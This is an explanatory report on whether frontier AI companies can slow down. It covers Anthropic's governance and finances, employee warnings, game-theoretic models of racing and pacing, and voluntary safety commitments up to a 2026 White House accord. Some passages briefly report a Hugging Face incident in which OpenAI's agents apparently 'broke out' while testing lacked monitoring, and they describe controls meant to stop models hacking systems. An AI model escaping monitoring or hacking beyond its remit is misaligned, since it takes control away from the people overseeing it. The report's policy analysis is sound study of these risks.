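Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its own account of its governance, the company says this status gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. Under Delaware law, directors meet their duty to balance these interests if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is one that some person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so members of the public who might be harmed cannot. The status therefore protects a chief executive who wants to slow down from most complaints about lost profit, but it does almost nothing to make an unwilling chief executive slow down.

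Compulsion would have to come from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The original design, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out, let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. They can now elect and remove a majority. But the public offering of 2026 added a second centre of power, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. The S-1, which contains the prospectus, describes five classes of stock:

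| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

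Each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic told prospective buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

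Public shareholders therefore can't vote Amodei out for being too cautious. A shareholder who bought after reading the prospectus's warning of catastrophe would also struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden its reasons for caution. A split among the founders is more dangerous to Amodei. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders, so a disagreement about slowing down could give investors control of general shareholder decisions.

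The harder case is a chief executive who ought to slow down and won't. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees don't manage the company or set its strategy. They would have to replace directors, who would then have to replace the chief executive, and they would face the problem that OpenAI's board faced. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers support this view. In October 2026 there were four trustees and one empty seat. The four were the head of a global health charity, a national security analyst, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist who advises the government. None of them had made a career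 in AI safety.

Anthropic's structure depends heavily on the founders' judgment. The trust should gain power if they leave, because the Class F share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Until then, the founders whom the trust might need to restrain are also the people best able to resist it.

### The cost of going slower

Investors bring money as well as votes, and a company that trains frontier models needs that money to secure data centres and chips long before it knows what its next model will earn. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it earned $16.8 billion. This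 spending pays off only if revenue keeps growing very fast, which depends on Anthropic having models that customers prefer to a rival's.

Amazon and Google have almost no votes at Anthropic, but they can put pressure on it because they supply much of the computing it runs on. Google also competes with it.

The cost of a short delay is still smaller than these figures suggest. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter. If, pessimistically, a six-week delay in training pushed the whole growth curve back by six weeks, the following quarter's revenue would be about $3.8 billion lower at that growth rate, and later quarters would also suffer. Mowshowitz calculates that before the share offering Anthropic had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised, and that it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, so it could afford a six-week delay. A halt of a year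 or two would be much harder, because the company would owe rent on idle data centres and lose customers to competitors.

Anthropic's business plan makes a long halt harder still. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the plan centers on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Some of this is to be expected in a document meant to sell shares. But Anthropic has told its new shareholders that its success depends on recursive self-improvement, the development its chief executive most wants to slow.

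*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman ruled out an offering in 2026, citing what safety and alignment would require and the need for the industry and governments to work together. Later that month he said OpenAI would delay until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private spares a company quarterly results and a daily share price, which make it harder to be patient, but the company still needs capital. In November 2025 Altman had put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, against revenue running at just over $20 billion a year. Basu notes that while OpenAI was delaying its offering, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such a price expect growth whether or not the shares trade on an exchange.

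### Warnings from the staff

OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave together. Employees who want their company to slow down have mostly acted alone or in very small groups, with much less effect.

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to a reprint in the Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result of their warning. *OpenAI had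 warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported in August that the company had also missed other signs of trouble before the break-in.

In a Chinese summary of the Times article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts immediately when outside researchers report a flaw. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster. His statement doesn't contradict the emails. Employees also told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved. If so, a chief executive can sincerely believe the warnings while the people below him work to meet a release date.

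Others have left. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, departed in July as the company merged its safety and research groups under a new vice-president, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). Such a merger may bring safety staff closer to decisions about training, or it may leave them reporting to someone with a launch to deliver. In October David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned after three and a half years and called the company's culture "broken". His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

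Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 reached far more people. About 100 million people saw his posts within two days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Evan Hubinger replied in support of him, writing that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, Axios reported.

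Then Amodei, the chief executive, agreed too, saying in a reply quoted by paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." On September 12 he published the first of his essays on slowing the growth of capabilities. It is unclear whether the resignation hurried the essay. Anthropic went on building, and paddo reasonably concludes that Coxon and Amodei had never really disagreed about the facts. They disagreed about what a person who accepts those facts should do, and only Amodei had the authority to decide for the company.

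### Protection for those who speak

Employees can warn managers or the public about a risk only if they can bear the consequences. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter describing a more basic problem. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

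California narrowed that gap with a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The companies must also run an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who used it what they are doing about the report. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a pretraining team, as Coxon was, might not qualify. The protection applies to reports made to managers or the authorities, not to disclosures to a newspaper.

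Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects its employees when they report suspected securities fraud, which could include a false statement to investors about safety. But a company that takes a terrible risk and honestly discloses it has not committed fraud, so the act would do little for its employees.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn in a dispute over the difference between an approved report and a leak. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, and OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", in the words of ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Both accounts could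 be true. AI companies have real secrets, including details that would help someone steal a model, and they can't let every employee decide what to release. But the company that writes the confidentiality rules also decides who has broken them, and colleagues will notice the dismissals whatever the company's reasons were.

Even a whistleblower law that perfectly protected employees from retaliation couldn't make anyone act on their warnings. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives used the approved route, and the Times described no retaliation, but the executives gave the schedule priority.

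### What careful leaders have given up

Supporters of taking part in the race, however, argue that a commercially successful company with loyal investors, plenty of cash and founders who can't be outvoted can make choices that would ruin a weaker one. Some evidence supports this, and it has become stronger.

Anthropic's earliest example of restraint came before its commercial success. It had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the consumer market, and the race began anyway. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. The government responded by treating the company as a threat to the military's supply chain. The refusal was principled and costly,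 but it concerned how customers use a model rather than how fast the company builds the next one.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists the measures that Amodei announced on November 30, which concern speed. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, including several of its most senior capabilities leaders. It also won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it.

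OpenAI also delayed training runs after the Hugging Face incident, and it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). That incident, an embarrassing break-in, prompted OpenAI's delays, whereas Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's. Anthropic's delays are therefore better evidence that a leader can act before being forced to.

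Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on news of the six-week delay, after dipping below their $83 offering price the week before. One morning's price is weak evidence, and shareholders may have thought so short a delay hardly mattered. Still, the rise counts against the idea that investors immediately punish any restraint.

In all these cases, executives made the choice themselves. No board, trust or investor is known to have imposed a slowdown on a frontier company whose leaders opposed it. The concessions have been brief or limited, and Amodei calls Anthropic's latest ones experiments rather than permanent commitments. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, but he has imposed a wait of only 14 days on his own company. He points out that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart,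 so even six weeks is a large part of a lead.

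## When rivals race and when they hold back

A company that delays its next model loses less ground if its rivals delay theirs too, and some rivals say they would. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins with this exchange and examines why people who seem to want the same thing find it so hard to coordinate.

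AI companies could be in either of two situations that look alike from outside. Each company might gain by racing even if its rivals stopped, or each might be glad to stop if it could trust the others to do the same.

### A payoff table for two companies

People often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that this description fits only if the risk of catastrophe is low.

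Suppose that two companies can each build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each scores 0. A company that builds alone may succeed, which is worth 10 to it and −10 to its rival, or it may lose control of the system, which costs both companies 90. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system matters. The structure comes from the essay, but the numbers are illustrative. Company A can then expect these payoffs:

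| | Risk of catastrophe 5% | Risk of catastrophe 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 5 | −10 |
| Only B builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

At a 5% risk, A does better by building whether B pauses (5 rather than 0) or builds (−4.5 rather than −14). The same is true for B, so both build and score −4.5, although both would have scored 0 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side could rely much on the other's promise to pause without someone to enforce it.

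At a 20% risk, A should still build if B does. But if B pauses, A should pause as well, since building alone now scores −10. The game has two *equilibria*, outcomes in which neither company gains by changing only its own choice. In one, both companies build, and in the other, which they both prefer, they pause. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit each. An agreement to pause then needs no penalties, but each company must be able to trust the other to keep it.

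The prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when the risk of catastrophe reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from catastrophe, because building alone then stops being worthwhile. In the example, this threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. It would be 50% if catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if catastrophe were 99 times as bad.

The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in this formula. That is surprising, because company leaders often justify their work by what would happen if someone worse got there first. But this harm does affect how much trust a pause requires. At a 20% risk, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to pause. If the harm from losing were 40 instead of 10, A would need to be 67% sure. A pause also requires a lot of trust when the risk is just above the switching point. With the original payoffs and a 12%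 risk, A would have to be 81% sure, so ordinary doubts can prevent a pause even when it is in everyone's interest.

Whether the real companies are in a stag hunt depends on how likely their leaders think a catastrophe is, and how bad they think it would be compared with the benefit of winning. According to the essay, Musk and Amodei have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Altman and Hassabis have said only that it isn't zero. Anyone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks catastrophe at least nine times as bad as winning is good has no reason to build alone. One reader objected that powerful people may not weigh the two like that. Someone who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing and death might value winning very highly, which would move the switching point back towards 50%.

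### Skill, care and the winner's risk

Companies also decide how much care to take while they build. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works safely, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

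A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster if e is 1.

Taking slightly less care makes a team slightly more likely to win, but if the team was going to win anyway, it only makes the victory more dangerous. When no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, these two effects balance at a care level of μ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams, or at full care if the formula gives more than 1. A high μ makes the race safer because skill then mostly determines who wins, so a team gains little by taking less care.

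With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With more teams, each one is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making a win riskier. Enmity also raises the risk, and halving it cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

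Surprisingly, the risk of disaster rises when teams know how skilled they are. A team that knows it is weak takes less care to compensate. When every team knows every skill level, the strongest team takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead of the next one chooses a care level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Teams that don't know how skilled they are can't adjust their care in this way.

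Extra teams and more knowledge do not always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own.

Each team in this model chooses once, like the companies in the payoff table, and cannot respond to what the others have done. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma partly for this reason, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A model can show that effect only if it lets teams respond to each other over time.

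### Racing and pacing over time

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can each change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold can represent progress in alignment research or how well institutions are prepared. It rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, so a racing company's capability always grows faster than the threshold.

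There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced company stays at or below the safety threshold. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time. The rate of disaster, called the *hazard* λ, stays level or rises as the company moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company racing at full speed raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow at rate α − β when both race at full speed.

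*Pacing* here means that both companies move at speed *g*, level with the safety threshold. Their profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but they face no danger. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which the companies discount future profits, and suppose that the hazard is constant above the threshold. Starting from the threshold, each company's future profits are worth the following multiples of its current yearly profit:

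joint pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

joint racing = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

These are versions of the standard formula for valuing a growing income, with danger acting as extra discounting. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger the companies avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. If α − β = 0.10, *g* = 0.5, *r* = 0.15 and λ = 0.08, pacing is worth 1/0.10, or 10 years' current profit, and racing is worth 1/0.13, or about 7.7 years' profit. Both companies would therefore rather pace.

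The companies may still race. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when λ is greater than (1 − g)α, a higher threshold because β is no longer subtracted. When both companies slow down, each loses some of its own growth but is also harmed less by its rival's, so its net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). If its rival will race regardless, a company that slows down loses the full (1 − g)α, because the harm from its rival's growth does not fall.

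A company that slows down alone also gains little safety. The danger to both companies depends on the more advanced one, so if the two are level, one slowing alone changes nothing. If the leader slows, the danger falls only until its rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead slows to the safe speed, waits for its rival to draw level and then races again. It earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival had also been willing to slow down, the same wait would have led to permanent safety.

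With α at 0.20 and β at 0.10, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.10, which gives three regions:

| Yearly hazard λ | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10 | 11.1 | Racing only |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing only |

The middle row resembles the stag hunt. Companies can keep pacing themselves in this case without a regulator, because each knows that speeding up would set off a race. But if each expects the other to race, both will, which confirms the expectation. Neither company can then end the race by slowing down alone.

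The same calculation gives a reason not to delay restraint. If both companies have already passed the safety threshold, then with the numbers above and a hazard of 0.08, they would willingly pause together if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they would earn more by racing on, because by pausing they would give up growth while the systems they have already built remained dangerous.

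Faster safety research can prevent racing as well as reduce accidents, because it lowers the hazard cutoffs. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.04, and a hazard of 0.08 would be high enough to rule out racing. This assumes that the danger appears at full strength as soon as the companies cross the threshold. If it builds gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances.

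### What rivals can see of each other

Companies use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag between building a model and deploying it. Rivals can't see the model during the lag, so a company that breaks an understanding to pace themselves can build up a lead before anyone responds. A longer lag allows a bigger lead, which makes breaking the understanding more tempting.

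The harder the companies compete, the less secrecy their restraint can survive. With a hazard of 0.08 and the numbers above, pacing can survive a lag of up to about eight years under the formula. If each company takes far more business from the other, with α at 0.50 and β at 0.40, that limit falls to about 1.4 years, even though the difference between α and β is still 0.10 and joint pacing is therefore worth exactly as much as before. The shorter figure is probably the better guide because frontier companies sell similar products to the same customers, but nobody has measured either rate.

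This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge increased the danger, though the two appear to conflict. The models differ in what rivals learn and what they can do about it. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, then make one irrevocable choice. A close race frightens them into taking less care. In the 2026 model, companies learn how fast their rivals are moving and can respond, so a company that speeds up can expect the others to follow. An outside evaluation of a new AI model could have both effects, by showing a company that its lead is smaller than it thought and reassuring it that nobody has secretly sped up.

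Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as staff from METR, could shorten the lag by following what happens inside a company before release. This would encourage restraint only if rivals learned what the evaluators see, and redactions like Anthropic's would limit how much they learn. Even complete openness wouldn't rule out racing when both racing and restraint are possible, since companies could still race while seeing each other do the same.

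When companies doubt each other's willingness to stop, faster news of a stop can help or hurt. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, assumes that stopping is permanent and that each company suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. In one very dangerous example, each puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at only about 8%. If news of a stop takes three periods to arrive on average, the two can still stop together. If it takes one period, they can't, and they race until disaster strikes. If it takes half a period, stopping becomes possible again.

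Faster news about a rival does harm at first because a company loses less by waiting. Each company would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When news travels faster still, a company can stop first without losing much, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow. Governments or companies that improve monitoring only halfway could therefore make things worse if trust is low to begin with.

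### More than two companies

Most of these models have two identical players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models a race to build powerful AI, lists this among its limitations, since the real race may include many private companies and smaller states.

Restraint can still be possible with more companies. If everyone can see immediately when a company stops, Fudenberg and Koh's argument for stopping extends to any number of them, because each one that stops knows the rest will see it and have a reason to follow. But six companies are harder to monitor well than two, and the models with more companies mostly point towards greater danger.

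*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Past a critical market size, companies race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Mergers could reduce the risk in some circumstances, but they would also leave fewer people in control of the technology.

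Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies from the point at which AI automates machine learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race. A common rule limiting the share of computing power each may use to make models more capable would extend it to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe during it from 75% to about 4%.

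The companies race because each wants the prize for finishing first and bears only part of the catastrophic risk that its own speed creates. The prize explains most of the difference in Gan's main case, although the share depends on which of the two factors he removes first.

Gan took the 18-month and 75% figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose that speed. His model therefore estimates how much a common rule would slow companies if they raced that fast, not whether they will. Even that estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger. If the assumed racing period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition in the model makes companies choose that speed.

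His more general results are easier to believe. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the world is much less protected than if all three had adopted it. A modest cut also adds little time. Reducing the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 25% lengthens the period from 18 months to only 22, because the total supply of computing power keeps growing. Since the White House accord doesn't limit speed, Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

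Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because moving faster would no longer put any of them ahead. In practice, companies publish late and withhold their most valuable findings. Immediate publication would also help foreign rivals and anyone looking to misuse the technology.

### Disagreement, and harm to everyone else

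In both Armstrong's and Fudenberg and Koh's models, the players agree about how dangerous the technology is. The people who run AI companies don't, and the payoff table shows that this can lead a worried company to race because its rival isn't worried enough. Suppose company A believes that the risk of catastrophe is 20% and company B believes it is 5%. B will build regardless of what A does. A knows this and builds too, because its payoff is then −18 if it builds and −26 if it holds back.

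*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this problem to the unilateralist's curse, since even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. In the example, evidence that changed B's mind about the danger would do more good than any promise from A. If B believed the risk was 20%, it would have its own reason to pause as long as A did. This is an argument for the companies' warnings, at least when they come with evidence that a sceptical rival can check.

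The models also leave out nearly everyone a disaster would affect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies weighing the risk of disaster count only their own lost profits. At a hazard of 0.04 a year, racing is worth 11.1 to each company and pacing is worth 10, so both would choose to race even if they could sign a perfectly enforceable agreement to slow down. The companies would have no coordination problem, but ten years of racing at that hazard would expose the public to about a 33% chance of disaster.

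Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing becomes easier to sustain if companies take some of society's losses into account. Many company leaders say they do, and their warnings about extinction suggest that some mean it. But Gan's common rule, too, maximises the companies' joint payoff, so the pace that is best for everyone could be slower than the one the companies would agree on among themselves.

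### How people behave in a race

These theories describe players who calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and had each run an imaginary technology company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

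Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in the short run. If both players chose Safe in a round, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

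The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support either of two predictions the researchers had made before the experiment: that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general willingness to gamble would affect their choices.

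The rival's last move predicted a player's next choice much better. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would do the same were about 2.4 times as high, after controlling for the player's own last choice and position in the race. This is close to the behaviour that sustains both pacing and racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies expect others to speed up if they do.

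The evidence on players who were behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of switching to Unsafe rose by about a third for each full step the player was behind. Falling a full step behind takes two rounds of choosing Safe while the rival chooses Unsafe. But among players whose own last choice was Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect after both players chose Safe only just reached statistical significance, and only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. The researchers found it while exploring the data after their planned tests had failed.

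The experiment therefore gives some evidence that careful players abandon caution when they fall behind, but it doesn't show that whoever is behind is generally more reckless. The rules may also have encouraged trailing players to choose Unsafe. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so someone who stayed behind could choose Unsafe every time and lose nothing. By contrast, a trailing AI company can cause a catastrophe without catching up, and others would share the harm.

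In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and extended it to groups of three, four and five. Unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave. The prediction that more rivals make a race more dangerous still rests mostly on theory.

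## What voluntary commitments bind companies to

Rival companies that would all prefer to slow down need some reason to expect that the others will. The easiest way to give one is to promise in public, and AI companies have made many promises since 2023, some to governments and some in policies they wrote themselves. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep.

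How tightly a voluntary commitment binds a company depends on four parts. The *trigger* is the event that puts the commitment into effect, such as a model passing a test of dangerous knowledge. The *duty* is what the company must then do. The *check* is how anyone else finds out whether the company did it, and the *consequence* is what the company loses by breaking its word.

The last two matter only in combination. Let *K* be the cost of keeping a promise, *p* the chance that someone discovers a breach, and *L* the loss to the company if they do. A company that cared only about money would keep its word if

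K < p × L

On the pessimistic assumption used earlier, a six-week delay in training would cost Anthropic about $3.8 billion in the following quarter's revenue. If the company had promised such a delay and outsiders had an even chance of noticing that it hadn't happened, the loss from being caught would have to exceed $7.6 billion to make the promise worth keeping. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the loss would have to exceed $38 billion. If either the chance of discovery (*p*) or the loss (*L*) is zero, the company has no reason except conscience to keep its promise. Conscience may be enough for some leaders, but a rival deciding whether to slow down can't easily tell which ones.

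### Washington in 2023, Seoul in 2024

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Another nine companies joined over the following year. According to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023), the first seven agreed to let outside "domain experts" examine their products and to share information with each other. Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* welcomed the promise of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a system before its release. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces, which would give anyone who copied them the model.

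Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out that the commitments were non-binding and covered only future models more capable than those already available. The exemption for existing models has mattered less each year, since nearly any new frontier model surpasses those of mid-2023. The vagueness of the duties has mattered more, because a company could red-team a model for a day or for three months, find something alarming, and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its word. Tech Policy Press' *how tech companies can make recent ai commitments count* called the commitments vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. They were to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", which could take a long time in the United States.

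Sixteen companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to use it to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

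In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to stop if they crossed certain risk thresholds, and to publish the terms by the Paris summit. But each company chose its own thresholds and would judge for itself whether it had crossed one. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline, and the draft applied to future models. It then missed its own date for the final version, which appeared in August 2025. The same month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring them. Both sides could defend their positions because the signers had promised transparency without agreeing how soon after a release they had to provide it.

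### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord came after the Hugging Face break-in and similar disclosures by other companies. Its full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, although Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note that "super intelligence" here is simply President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

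1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that tests whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls from outside.
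4. An independent committee of the board, which receives the reports of all these people and sees that the company fixes what they identify.

Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, were not among them.

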